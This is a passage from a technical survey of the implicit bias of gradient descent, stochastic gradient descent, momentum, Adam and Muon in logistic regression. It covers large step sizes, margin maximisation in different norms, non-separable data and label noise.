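In the example above, the oscillation lasted only a few steps. In *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) proved that with two inputs and a large enough η, the time to reach the stable phase is at most of order n/γ + log(1/γ)/γ², however large η is.

The argument is geometric. The region of low loss widens along the maximum-margin direction, and the negative gradient points into it. w can keep missing this region only by repeatedly jumping across it, and each jump multiplies the component of w along û by at least 1 + γ². This component is at least ηγ/2 after the first step and can never exceed roughly η/γ. Both bounds are proportional to η, so the maximum number of jumps doesn't depend on η.

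Crawshaw and Liu also tested 256 images of handwritten digits, which have far more than two inputs, and found that increasing η did not prolong the oscillation. They conjectured that this holds in any dimension, but Wen, Wen and Teng (2026) disproved it in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*. For a fixed number of points n and a small enough margin, the worst-case time grows like (log η)^k, where k = min(n, d) − 2 and d is the number of inputs.

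The delay comes from points that temporarily contribute almost nothing to the gradient. While the other points move the weights, such a point's signed margin slowly falls until its contribution matters again. This can repeat about log η times, and each additional point and dimension can add another level of repetition. In a simulation with three points and three inputs, the loss kept oscillating after the neuron classified all the points correctly.

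Gong and Li independently proved an upper bound of the form C(log η)^p, where p depends only on the margin and the rank of the data. Both results improve on a bound proportional to η once η is large enough, but the required η can be enormous. For γ = 0.1 and a rank of at least 114, Gong and Li's formula gives p = 228, and (log η)^228 is larger than η until η exceeds about 10⁷³⁶. But for three points, the bound of Wen and colleagues grows only like log η.

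Two further results use steps that change during training. Zhang and colleagues divide a large step size η by the loss. After 1/γ² steps, the average of all the weight vectors so far has a loss of at most e^(−γ²η/4), and increasing η makes this bound as small as desired. They also show that for some data with very many points, any method that moves only along combinations of the gradients needs at least 1/(30γ²) steps just to separate the classes, so no such method can do much better in general. Under exponential loss, we can turn their loss bound into a margin bound by dividing by the greatest possible length of the averaged vector. But this guarantees a margin of only about γ²/2 however long training runs, which for γ = 0.1 is a twentieth of the maximum.

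Kale, Marion and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression*, prove that the loss can fall quickly without ever rising. They fix a schedule of growing steps in advance, using the value of γ, and show that the loss stays below 1/η_t. They call the convergence exponential, but by their formula η_t grows roughly like exp((1.5γ²t)^(1/3)), so this bound falls faster than any power of 1/t and more slowly than a true exponential.

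| Result | Step size | Conditions beyond separability | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | any constant | support vectors span the data and have positive coefficients | loss and direction |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | any constant | none | time to stable descent, loss |
| Crawshaw and Liu | large constant | two inputs | time to stable descent, loss |
| Gong and Li | large constant | none | time to stable descent, loss |
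| Wen and colleagues | large constant | fixed n; small γ for the lower bound | time to stable descent, loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | large, divided by the loss | none | loss of the averaged weights |
| Kale and colleagues | growing, fixed in advance | γ known | loss |

### The classifiers along the way

Because convergence takes so long, it matters what the neuron computes in the meantime. Raudys says a sigmoid neuron can pass through seven classifiers and names six of them, in order: nearest class means, regularised discriminant analysis, Fisher's linear discriminant, a generalised version of it, the minimum-error classifier and the maximum-margin classifier. He credits the finding to his 1996 conference paper.

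We can derive the early stages by expanding the loss around w = 0. For small signed margins,

log(1 + e^(−u)) ≈ (2 − u)²/8 + constant,

so a sigmoid neuron trained with cross-entropy begins like a linear neuron trained on squared loss with target 2. Squared error with a sigmoid gives (2 − u)²/16, which leads along the same path at half the speed. Let m be the sum of the (reflected) training points and S the sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. Gradient flow from w = 0 on the approximate cross-entropy loss then follows

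w(t) = 2S⁻¹(I − e^(−St/4))m.

At first w(t) ≈ (t/2)m, which for classes of equal size has the direction of the nearest-means classifier.

If the approximation held forever, w(t) would tend to 2S⁻¹m. For classes of equal size with means μ and −μ, this vector points in the direction of C⁻¹μ, where C is the within-class covariance matrix. This is the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which the inputs vary a lot.

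At intermediate times, gradient flow multiplies the component of m along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s by 2(1 − e^(−st/4))/s. Regularised discriminant analysis, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue, would multiply it by 2/(s + λ). With λ = 4/t, the two factors agree when st is very small or very large and are similar in between, so training longer has much the same effect as regularising less.

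As the weights grow, the approximation fails. With squared error and targets 0 and 1, the total loss becomes roughly the number of misclassified points, which is what the minimum-error classifier minimizes. Cross-entropy has no such stage, because the loss of a misclassified point keeps growing with the weights. Once every point is on the correct side, the neuron's hyperplane turns towards the maximum-margin hyperplane.

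A neuron doesn't always pass through all these stages. If it starts with large weights, it misses the early ones. With targets such as 0.1 and 0.9, a finite weight vector minimises the error on typical data, so the neuron never reaches the last ones. The data can also make it skip a stage. For the points (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3), all with label +1, a linear neuron moves from the direction (4, 5) to the least-squares direction (1, 2), so w₂/w₁ rises from 1.25 to 2. A sigmoid neuron trained on squared error with targets 0 and 1 also starts in the direction (4, 5), but its ratio rises only to about 1.3 before falling towards ½, the maximum-margin value. The sigmoid saturates on (3, 3) before the neuron can get near the least-squares direction.

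### Is it better to stop early?

The best stage depends on the data. Raudys compares two problems with 100 inputs, in which both the nearest-means classifier and Fisher's discriminant would reach an error of 3% on new points with unlimited training data. In the first problem, the classes differ only along a direction in which the inputs hardly vary. The nearest-means classifier has an error of 49.7% after training on 200 points per class, which is barely better than guessing. In the second problem, its error is only 3.2% after training on five points per class. Fisher's discriminant has an error of 5.8% in both problems with 200 points per class. The neuron therefore has to train well beyond the first stage in the first problem, while its first step is already close to the best possible in the second.

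Soudry and colleagues argue for training longer because the margin can still improve considerably when the training error is zero and the loss is extremely small. They add that longer training can be worthwhile even if the loss on held-out validation data is rising. If the maximum-margin hyperplane misclassifies a new point, with y(ŵ·x) = −c, the cross-entropy on that point grows like c log t, so the validation loss can rise without limit while the number of validation errors stays the same or falls.

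The rising loss matters, however, to someone who needs probabilities. Suppose 80% of inputs of a certain kind have label +1. The best output for these inputs is 0.8, which corresponds to a pre-activation of 1.4 and an expected cross-entropy of 0.50. If training continues until the pre-activation is 13.8, the neuron still predicts the same class, but its output is 0.999999 and the expected cross-entropy is 2.76. Since the weights of a neuron trained on separable data grow without bound, its outputs eventually become overconfident wherever the true labels are uncertain.

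Stopping early also loses less margin than one might expect from the 1/log t rate, because much of the turn towards the maximum-margin direction happens at the start. In the two-point example, gradient flow starts 37° away from that direction and is within 11.2° of it at t = 10.

Bao studied this early phase for exponential loss. The weight vector w turns no faster than the length of the gradient divided by the length of w. After a while this ratio is of order 1/(t log t), and its integral grows only like log log t. The time needed for a given amount of turning is therefore doubly exponential in that amount, which is practical only for a moderate turn. Bao proves a doubly exponential bound on the time until the cosine of the angle reaches 1 − δ, and shows that this form is tight.

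The guarantee typically covers cosines up to about √γ, compared with γ for the classical analysis of the perceptron. For γ = 0.1, these cosines correspond to angles of 72° and 84°. In Bao's simulations, the weights came much closer to the maximum-margin direction early on, but the theorem does not explain the turn beyond the guaranteed angle.

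## Do stochastic and adaptive methods choose the same hyperplane?

Stochastic gradient descent and momentum lead to the same maximum-margin hyperplane as plain gradient descent. Methods that rescale each weight's step separately often don't, because they maximise the margin relative to a different measure of the weight vector's length. Adam, a widely used method of this kind, eventually reaches the usual maximum-margin hyperplane if its formula includes a fixed positive constant, and a different one if it doesn't. But the constant is usually so small that Adam can stay near the other hyperplane for a very long time.

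### The measure of length decides the margin

Gradient descent moves in the direction in which the loss falls fastest per unit of Euclidean distance. Measuring distance differently gives a different method. For any norm ‖·‖ (a measure of length), steepest descent adds to w a multiple of the vector v that minimises

∇L(w)·v + ½‖v‖².

- With the Euclidean norm, v is −∇L(w), so this is gradient descent.
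- With the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, only the weight with the steepest slope changes. This is coordinate descent.
- With the maximum norm, the largest absolute value of any entry, all weights change by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This is sign descent.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that under exponential loss on separable data, steepest descent maximises

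min_i (w·x_i)/‖w‖

in its own norm. If only one direction attains the maximum, w converges to that direction from any start. The step size must stay below a fixed bound and below 1/(B²L(w)), where B is the largest value of v·x_i for any training point and any v of length 1. (The printed theorem asks only for a step below the larger of these bounds, but the proof uses both.)

The proof is short for sign descent with vanishingly small steps. Let every weight move at speed 1, which affects only how fast w travels along its path. The loss then falls at the rate G, the sum of the absolute slopes |∂L/∂w_j|. Let γ∞ be the largest margin in the maximum norm, and let w* attain it with entries between −1 and 1. Then

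G ≥ −∇L(w)·w* = Σ e^(−u_i)(w*·x_i) ≥ γ∞L(w),

so −log L rises at a rate of at least γ∞. Starting from w = 0, where L = n, every signed margin is at least γ∞t − log n at time t, and no weight is larger than t. The margin in the maximum norm is therefore at least γ∞ − (log n)/t, which tends to γ∞. With the Euclidean norm in place of the maximum norm, this becomes the argument of Ji and Telgarsky for gradient descent.

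A single training point, (2, 1) with label +1, is enough to distinguish the three methods. Adding its mirror image, (−2, −1) with label −1, gives an equivalent example.

| Method | Limiting direction | Euclidean margin | L1 margin | Maximum-norm margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.236 | 1.667 | 2.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.121 | 1.5 | 3 |

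Each method finds the hyperplane with the largest margin in its own norm. All three margins are distances from the point to the hyperplane, but they differ in how they measure the change in the inputs that moves the point there. The L1 margin counts only the largest change in any one input, and the maximum-norm margin adds up the changes in all inputs.

Different methods can choose the same hyperplane. In the two-point example, (1, ½) also has the largest L1 margin, so coordinate descent ends at the usual maximum-margin hyperplane. In the maximum norm, every direction (1, r) with r between ½ and 1 ties for the largest margin. Sign descent raises both weights at the same speed, so it ends at (1, 1), where the Euclidean margin is 0.707, compared with 0.894 at (1, ½).

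The principle requires that the loss have no minimum at a finite w. For squared loss, Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent in the L4/3 norm on two points with three inputs each and found that the limit depended on the step size. Even with vanishingly small steps, the limit was not the solution with the smallest L4/3 norm.

### Boosting

Boosting combines many simple classifiers, called weak learners, into a better one. If each input of a neuron is the output of one weak learner, coordinate descent on the exponential loss is the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. At each step, it increases the weight of the weak learner that currently lowers the loss fastest. Several researchers had shown before 2018 that AdaBoost converges to the maximum L1 margin if its steps are small enough. Gunasekar and colleagues generalised a 2013 proof by Telgarsky.

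The limit on the step size is necessary. Gunasekar and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rudin and others showing that exact line search, which moves each chosen weight to the point of lowest loss, can lead to a direction that doesn't maximize the L1 margin. In the two-point example, raising w₂ always lowers the loss, so the first exact step would be infinitely long.

### Stochastic gradient descent

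Instead of a single random point, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can use a small set of training points at each step, called a minibatch:

w(t+1) = w(t) + η Σ |ℓ′(u_i)| x_i, summed over the minibatch.

For a loss with a finite minimum, SGD with a fixed step size usually keeps fluctuating around that minimum. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2019) proved that this doesn't happen for a linear neuron on separable data, under the same assumptions on the loss as for gradient descent.

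The noise fades because the contributions of different points can't cancel. As we saw for gradient descent, the pulls sum to at most ‖ŵ‖ times the length of the full gradient. So when the full gradient is small, every pull is small, and so is the step from any minibatch. At a finite minimum, however, large contributions from different points can add up to zero, but a random selection of them does not.

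Nacson and colleagues cover two ways of choosing the minibatches:

- If SGD draws each minibatch at random, independently of the earlier ones, the result holds with probability one for η below 2γ²/(βσ⁴max), where γ is the maximum margin. In the two-point example with logistic loss, this bound is 0.4, compared with 2 for gradient descent. (The published bound has σ²max instead of σ⁴max, because the proof uses β as the smoothness constant of the total loss, which is actually βσ²max.)
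- If SGD uses every point exactly once per pass through the data, the result holds for any order of the points, even one chosen by an adversary. The bound on η is then roughly proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of minibatches per pass.

In both cases, for almost all data sets,

w(t) = ŵ log(ηt/K) + ρ(t),

with a bounded residual ρ(t). The loss therefore falls like 1/t and the direction converges at the rate 1/log t, as for gradient descent. For a ReLU neuron, Xu and colleagues used shrinking steps and averaged the weights, neither of which is necessary here.

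If the support vectors span the data, the residual converges to a vector that doesn't depend on η, the minibatch size or the random draws. In the two-point example, SGD with one random point per step draws each point about t/2 times in t steps, with a random deviation of order √t. Each weight grows like the logarithm of this count, so the deviation changes the weights only by order 1/√t, which goes to zero.

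Since t/K is the number of passes through the data, progress per pass depends only on η. Usually, η is the learning rate divided by the minibatch size, so a larger minibatch permits a proportionally larger learning rate. In an experiment with 2,048 points, Nacson and colleagues found that convergence per pass was nearly identical for all minibatch sizes when they scaled the learning rate this way.

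### Momentum

Gradient descent with momentum replaces the current gradient with a moving average of past ones:

m(t) = β₁m(t−1) + (1 − β₁)∇L(w(t)), w(t+1) = w(t) − ηm(t).

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* that gradient descent with momentum still converges to the maximum-margin direction. The theorem holds for losses with an exponential tail, any starting point and any fixed β₁ with 0 ≤ β₁ < 1. The bound on the step size is the same as without momentum. For almost all data sets, w(t) − ŵ log t stays bounded, so momentum with a fixed β₁ doesn't improve the logarithmic rate. They also proved that SGD with momentum has the same limit.

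The loss can now rise at some steps, because the average may point in a different direction from the current gradient. The proof instead uses the quantity

L(w(t)) + (β₁/(2(1 − β₁)η)) ‖w(t) − w(t−1)‖²,

which resembles potential plus kinetic energy and never rises. (The published formula has β₁ and 1 − β₁ the wrong way round.) It follows that the squared lengths of the steps have a finite sum, and so do those of the gradients. Late in training, the gradient changes very little over the few steps that dominate the average, so m(t) is nearly equal to it.

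Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky's faster momentum method applies momentum to variables attached to the training points. Wang and colleagues note that this is not equivalent to ordinary momentum on the weights.

### AdaGrad and Adam

Adaptive methods give each weight its own step size. AdaGrad divides the step for weight j by √G_j, where G_j is the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that under exponential loss, with suitable starting values and steps, every G_j stays bounded on separable data. The early gradients therefore have a permanent effect on the step sizes. Once the G_j have settled, AdaGrad behaves like gradient descent on rescaled inputs and minimises Σ √G_j w_j² instead of ‖w‖² under the margin constraints.

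AdaGrad's limiting direction depends on the initial values of G_j. For the point (2, 1), AdaGrad started at w = 0 moves in the direction (1, 1) if both sums start at zero, because it divides each slope by the same multiple of itself. If both sums start at the same very large value, the limiting direction is close to (2, 1).

Adam replaces the sum with a moving average v of squared slopes, so it forgets the early gradients. Its step is

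w(t+1) = w(t) − η_t m(t)/(√v(t) + ε),

where all operations apply to each weight separately. The stability constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Two theorems about full-batch Adam, which uses all training points at every step, seem to contradict each other:

- Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, set ε to zero and proved that Adam attains the maximum margin in the maximum norm. They assume that the average for v is at least as long as the one for m, that no entry of the initial gradient is zero, and that the steps shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. For steps proportional to t^(−a), the best rate they prove is log t/t^(1/3), at a = 2/3.
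- Wang, Meng and colleagues kept ε positive and the step size constant, and proved convergence to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction.

Both are correct. If the slope in a weight is much larger than ε and changes slowly, m/√v is close to 1 or −1 and Adam acts like sign descent. But on separable data every slope tends to zero, so with a fixed ε the denominator eventually becomes almost constant and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. Zhang and colleagues argue that the theory without ε is closer to practice, because people seldom train long enough to reach the second stage.

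### How long Adam takes to change hyperplanes

The point (2, 1) shows how slow the change is. Without the moving averages, each weight moves at speed |g|/(|g| + ε), where g is the slope of the loss in that weight and time is the sum of the step sizes. With exponential loss, ε = 10⁻⁸ and a start at w = 0, both weights at first grow at almost the same speed. The slope in w₂ falls to ε at about time 6.4, when w₂/w₁ is still 0.98. After that, the weights move more and more in the direction (2, 1) and w₂/w₁ falls towards its limit of 0.5, but it reaches 0.75 only at time 1.3 million and 0.6 at about 2 × 10²⁶.

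*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* proves that this separation holds generally for full-batch Adam with a small fixed ε. By the time the updates resemble gradient descent, the weight vector has a length of order log(1/ε). It must move a comparable distance to change direction noticeably, but the distance it travels now grows only logarithmically with elapsed time.

With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the updates become gradient-like after about (log 1/ε)² steps, but the number of steps needed to reach a fixed Euclidean margin that no maximum-norm solution reaches grows like a power of 1/ε. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the time until the updates change becomes a power of 1/ε, and the time to reach the margin becomes an exponential of such a power. In experiments with 64 points and 128 inputs, at the smallest ε of 10⁻¹¹, about 83% of the difference in Euclidean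 margin remained after the updates had become strongly gradient-like. The later change of hyperplane can improve or worsen the error on new points, depending on the data.

If ε shrinks during training, the limit can lie between the two hyperplanes. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent*, studied the version without moving averages, with ε proportional to e^(−κS), where S is the sum of the step sizes so far. For κ between 0 and γ∞, exponential loss and suitable steps, they proved that w/S converges to the vector u that minimises

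Σ_j [−|u_j| − log(1 − |u_j|)] subject to u·x_i ≥ κ for every i.

The smallest signed margin then grows like κS, so the gradient and ε shrink at the same exponential rate and neither dominates. As κ tends to 0, the direction approaches the Euclidean solution, and as κ tends to γ∞, it approaches a maximum-norm solution. For the point (2, 1), where γ∞ = 3, choosing κ = 1.5 gives the direction (1, 0.69). The theorem doesn't extend to Adam itself, whose steps in the experiments did not stay close enough to those of the simpler method for the proof to carry over.

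### Adam on one point at a time

Sampling leaves the limit of gradient descent unchanged, but it can change Adam's limit even without ε. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs data on which Adam with one training point per step converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction. In general, as v is averaged over more steps, this version of Adam maximises a margin in a norm that depends on the data.

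The points (1, 1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1), all with label +1, illustrate how this can happen. Their Euclidean maximum-margin direction is their sum, (3, 1, 1, 1), and their maximum-norm direction is (1, 1, 1, 1). If the pulls are equal, the full gradient is parallel to (3, 1, 1, 1), and full-batch Adam evens out its entries. But with one point per step, v is the same for all four weights because every entry of each point has size 1, so dividing by √v rescales the step without changing its direction. The steps then add up to a multiple of (3, 1, 1, 1).

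Baek and colleagues also proved that Signum, which moves each weight by the sign of its averaged gradient, attains the maximum-norm margin for any minibatch size. This result depends on the averaging. In the example, the sign of a single point's contribution is the point itself, so without momentum the steps would again add up to (3, 1, 1, 1). If the points come in a fixed order with equal pulls, a momentum parameter above 0.618 keeps all four averages positive, and w moves along (1, 1, 1, 1).

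### Muon and matrices of weights

When several neurons share the same inputs, their weights form a matrix W with one row per neuron. Multiplying by any matrix is equivalent to a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values, and the spectral norm of W is the largest of them. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries.

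Steepest descent in the spectral norm, called spectral descent, replaces every nonzero singular value of the gradient with 1, much as sign descent replaces each slope with its sign. Muon, which has attracted attention for training large language models, does the same to the singular values of a moving average of gradients. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, proved that both methods lead to the maximum margin in the spectral norm if the replacement is exact.

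In practice, Muon only approximately orthogonalizes the averaged gradient. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, then applies a polynomial to the singular values, usually five times, which brings most of them near 1. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that if the polynomial is applied a fixed number of times, ε is positive and the constant step size is small enough, the weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution in the Frobenius norm.

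The reason is much the same as for Adam. Once the gradient is far smaller than ε, the singular values that enter the polynomial are close to zero, where the polynomial is almost a straight line. Muon's usual polynomial has slope 3.4445 at zero, so five applications multiply all tiny singular values by about 485. This leaves their ratios unchanged, so the step is again a multiple of the gradient.

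Setting ε to zero does not necessarily restore the spectral margin. Wu and colleagues use a single training example, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The maximum-margin direction has diagonal entries in the ratio 2 to 1 for the Frobenius norm and 1 to 1 for the spectral norm. With the simpler polynomial 1.5s − 0.5s³ and ε = 0, the ratio converges to 1.57 with one application per step and to 1.22 with two, so neither limit maximizes the Frobenius or the spectral margin.

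Each application of this polynomial multiplies a tiny singular value by about 1.5, so the number of applications needed to bring it near 1 grows with the logarithm of its reciprocal. Wu and colleagues proved that Muon recovers the spectral margin if the number of applications grows logarithmically during training. For the usual polynomial, their proof also requires ε to change with the gradient.

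A single neuron's weight vector is a matrix with one row. Its only nonzero singular value is its Euclidean length, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal. Without momentum, exact Muon is therefore gradient descent with normalised steps, and approximate Muon changes only the length of each step. With suitable step sizes, both versions lead to the Euclidean maximum-margin hyperplane.

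## What happens when no hyperplane separates the data?

If no hyperplane separates the classes, a logistic neuron usually converges to the finite weight vector with the lowest loss, and its hyperplane does not maximise any margin. If a hyperplane can separate some of the points without misclassifying the others, part of the weight vector grows without bound and the rest settles at a finite value. Large steps, which are harmless on separable data, can make gradient descent cycle forever. A few wrong labels can also turn the hyperplane far from the one that misclassifies the fewest points.

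### A finite minimiser

Suppose that the input 1 appears four times in the training set, three times with label +1 and once with label −1. After reflection, three points are at 1 and one is at −1, so the total logistic loss is

3 log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^w).

The total loss is lowest at w = log 3 ≈ 1.10, where the neuron's output is 0.75, the share of +1 labels. A larger w would lower the loss on three points but raise it by more on the fourth.

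In general, the loss has a unique finite minimiser if every nonzero weight vector gives at least one point a negative signed margin. Lengthening w in any direction then eventually raises the loss. At the minimiser the gradient is zero, so

Σ |ℓ′(u_i)| x_i = 0.

Every training point has a positive weight in this sum, so the hyperplane depends on all the points, not only the nearest ones.

### Data with a separable part

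In a variant of the two-point example, (1, 0) appears four times, three times with label +1 and once with label −1, and (0, 2) still appears once with label +1. No hyperplane separates these points, but raising w₂ lowers the loss on (0, 2) without changing the loss on the others. Under gradient flow, w₁ tends to log 3 while w₂ grows like ½ log(4t), so the direction of w tends to (0, 1). Without the point labeled −1, it would tend to the direction of (1, ½).

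The limiting hyperplane passes through (1, 0), so the finite weight w₁, not the limiting direction, determines how the neuron classifies that input. This weight stays near 1.10, so the neuron keeps predicting +1 with probability 0.75.

Ji and Telgarsky proved that every data set divides into a separable part and a remainder. A point belongs to the separable part if some weight vector gives it a positive signed margin and gives no other point a negative one. Adding together one such vector for each point in the separable part produces a single vector that gives all of those points a positive signed margin and every remaining point a margin of zero.

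Let S be the span of the remaining points. If a vector classifies one of these points correctly, it misclassifies another, since otherwise the first would belong to the separable part. The total loss on these points therefore has a unique minimiser v̄ in S. This loss is also strongly convex on any bounded region of S, meaning its curvature there stays above some positive constant.

Gradient descent then does two things at once:

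- The component of w in S converges to v̄.
- The component perpendicular to S grows like log t. Its direction converges to ū, the maximum-margin direction of the separable points after projection onto the space perpendicular to S.

In the example, S is the first axis, v̄ = (log 3, 0) and ū = (0, 1).

Ji and Telgarsky prove their rates for logistic or exponential loss averaged over the points, with inputs of length at most 1 and w(0) = 0. With a constant step size of at most 1, the loss approaches its infimum at a rate of log²t/t. The proof compares w(t) with the vector v̄ + (log t/γ)ū, where γ is the margin of the projected separable points. The loss of this vector is within e^‖v̄‖/t of the infimum, and its length grows only like log t, so gradient descent doesn't have to move far to match its loss.

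When the step sizes shrink like 1/√t, the squared distance between v̄ and the component of w in S is at most of order log²t/√t. The squared distance between w/‖w‖ and ū is at most of order log log t/log t, so again the direction converges very slowly.

### Large steps can lead to a cycle

Wu and colleagues showed that on separable data, logistic regression can be trained with any constant step size. When the loss has a finite minimiser, the step size must be limited. Let λ be the largest curvature of the loss at the minimiser, and B the largest curvature anywhere. For the logistic loss, the curvature is largest at w = 0. A step size η below 2/B guarantees convergence from any start. Near the minimiser, each step multiplies the error in the most curved direction by 1 − ηλ, so the minimiser is unstable if η exceeds 2/λ.

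For the input that appears four times, λ = 3/4 and B = 1, so the thresholds are 2/λ = 2.67 and 2/B = 2. With η = 3, the weight ends up alternating between 0.40 and 2.22, and the output between 0.60 and 0.90. If the input instead had 99 labels of +1 and one of −1, 2/λ would be 25 times 2/B.

Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, asked whether every step size below 2/λ leads to the minimiser. With one input, they proved that step sizes up to 1/λ do, from any start. But for every c between 1 and 2, they can construct data on which gradient descent with step size c/λ settles into a cycle from some starts. With two or more inputs, they can do this for every c between 0 and 2. (Their definition of non-separable data also admits the mixed data above, which have no finite minimiser, so their results need the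 stricter condition.)

One of their data sets has 250 points at 1, 200 at −1 and 15 at 70. The minimiser is w = 0.22. With step size 1.5/λ, gradient descent can end up repeating the values

14.5, 11.8, 9.1, 6.4, 3.7, 1.2, −0.1.

The outliers at 70 contribute almost nothing to the gradient while w is clearly positive. At w = −0.1 the neuron misclassifies them, and their combined contribution raises w by about 14. The other points then lower w by at most 2.7 per step until it falls below zero again. If training starts close enough to 0.22, gradient descent with the same step size converges to the minimiser.

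Such cycles may be rare in practice. On two real data sets with inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, Meng and colleagues tried 1,024 starting points for each step size and saw no clear cycle at step sizes below 2/λ. Above 2/λ, cycles appeared, and their period doubled repeatedly as the step size grew, until the weights moved chaotically.

*Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (Meng, Goujaud and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs of equal length because the constructions relied on outliers. If these inputs are one-dimensional, gradient descent converges from any starting point for every step size below 2/λ. This remains true for inputs of different lengths if the largest is at most four times the smallest in absolute value.

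In two dimensions, gradient descent can fail to converge even when all the points have equal length. Their counterexample, after reflection, has 800 copies of (1, 0), one of (−1, 0), and four each of (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96). With step size 1.88/λ, the weights can alternate forever between (a, b) and (a, −b) for some a and b. At (a, b), the copies of (0.28, −0.96) have smaller signed margins than the copies of (0.28, 0.96) and pull w₂ down. At (a, −b), the copies of (0.28, 0.96) pull it back up.

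This happens because the points are distributed very unevenly. If the inputs are uniform on the sphere and the loss is an average over the whole distribution, every step size below 2/λ works, no matter how the labels depend on the inputs. Whether this holds for finite samples is an open question.

| Data with a finite minimiser | Step sizes that work from any start |
|---|---|
| Any | below 2/B |
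| One input | up to 1/λ |
| One input, sizes within a factor of 4 | below 2/λ |
| Uniform on the sphere, infinitely many points | below 2/λ |

### Why the logistic loss can miss the best hyperplane

With noisy labels, the goal is to misclassify as few new inputs as possible. Let OPT be the smallest share that any hyperplane through the origin misclassifies. The hyperplane that minimises the logistic loss can do far worse. Suppose that, after multiplying each input by its label (±1), 99 points are at 1 and one is at −1,000. Any positive w misclassifies only the outlier, so OPT is 1%. But the outlier's gradient is scaled by its distance from the origin, so at w = 0 it outweighs the gradients of the other 99 points combined. The loss is lowest at w ≈ −0.003, where the neuron misclassifies all 99.

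Guarantees therefore need assumptions about the inputs. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, compare the neuron with Vv̂, where v̂ is the unit weight vector of the best hyperplane and V > 0. If the inputs have length at most 1, the expected logistic loss of Vv̂ is at most

(1 + V)·OPT + φ(m) + e^(−Vm)

for every m > 0, where φ(m) is the probability that an input lies within distance m of the best hyperplane. The three terms cover the misclassified inputs, the inputs near the hyperplane, and all the others. With enough examples and steps, gradient descent gets within any ε of this loss. Each error costs at least log 2, so the bound on the loss also bounds the share of errors.

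Choosing V = log(1/OPT)/m reduces the last term to OPT. What remains depends on how many inputs lie near the hyperplane:

- If no input lies within γ of it, the error is at most of order OPT/γ, up to a logarithmic factor.
- If the density of the inputs in every direction is bounded, φ(m) is at most proportional to m. Choosing m = √OPT then gives an error of order √OPT, again up to a logarithmic factor.

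The paper proves the second bound for stochastic gradient descent when the inputs are unbounded but have exponentially decaying tails, as Gaussian inputs do. A loss with a polynomial tail requires a larger V, which weakens both bounds.

If OPT is 1%, √OPT is 10%, so the second bound allows far more error than the optimum. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) showed in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* that this bound can't be improved in general. In their example, a few mislabelled points far from the hyperplane limit the length of the minimiser to order 1/√OPT. At that length, correctly labelled points within about √OPT of the hyperplane still noticeably affect its direction. Because these points are unevenly distributed, they turn the hyperplane by an angle of order √OPT, and the neuron misclassifies a share of the inputs of the same order.

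If the density of the inputs changes smoothly with direction, the logistic minimiser's error is of order OPT, up to a logarithmic factor. Without this assumption, Ji and colleagues get the same bound by starting from the logistic solution and training further with the perceptron loss max(0, −u).

But no convex loss is fully satisfactory. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) proved that even with Gaussian inputs, flipping labels far from the origin can give the minimiser of every convex decreasing loss an error of order OPT·√log(1/OPT). Such a loss can't flatten as a point moves farther onto the wrong side, so distant points with wrong labels keep their influence.

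An alternative is to fix the length of w at 1 and use the loss 1/(1 + e^(u/s)), which levels off for badly misclassified points. With a suitable s, stochastic gradient descent reaches an error of O(OPT) + ε, for any ε > 0, on a broad class of distributions. If s is too small, only points near the hyperplane matter, and all of these may have wrong labels.

A sigmoid neuron with squared error can also limit the damage from a wrong label, because the gradient from a badly misclassified point shrinks toward zero. On separable data, the same effect can leave a point misclassified forever. In the example with the outlier at −1,000, gradient flow that starts from any w above about 0.005 classifies the other 99 points correctly, but from w = 0 it stops near w = −0.002 and misclassifies them.

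### Competing with the best neuron

Other guarantees compare the neuron's squared error with that of the best neuron, so OPT now means the lowest expected squared error. Frei, Cao and Gu, in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, limit the comparison to weight vectors of length at most 1 and start from w = 0. For bounded inputs and labels, they prove:

- an error of order OPT for strictly increasing activations, such as the sigmoid and leaky ReLU;
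- an error of order √OPT for the ReLU, if every two-dimensional projection of the inputs has a density above some positive constant near the origin;
- an error of OPT itself in both cases, if the labels are the output of a target neuron plus noise with mean zero.

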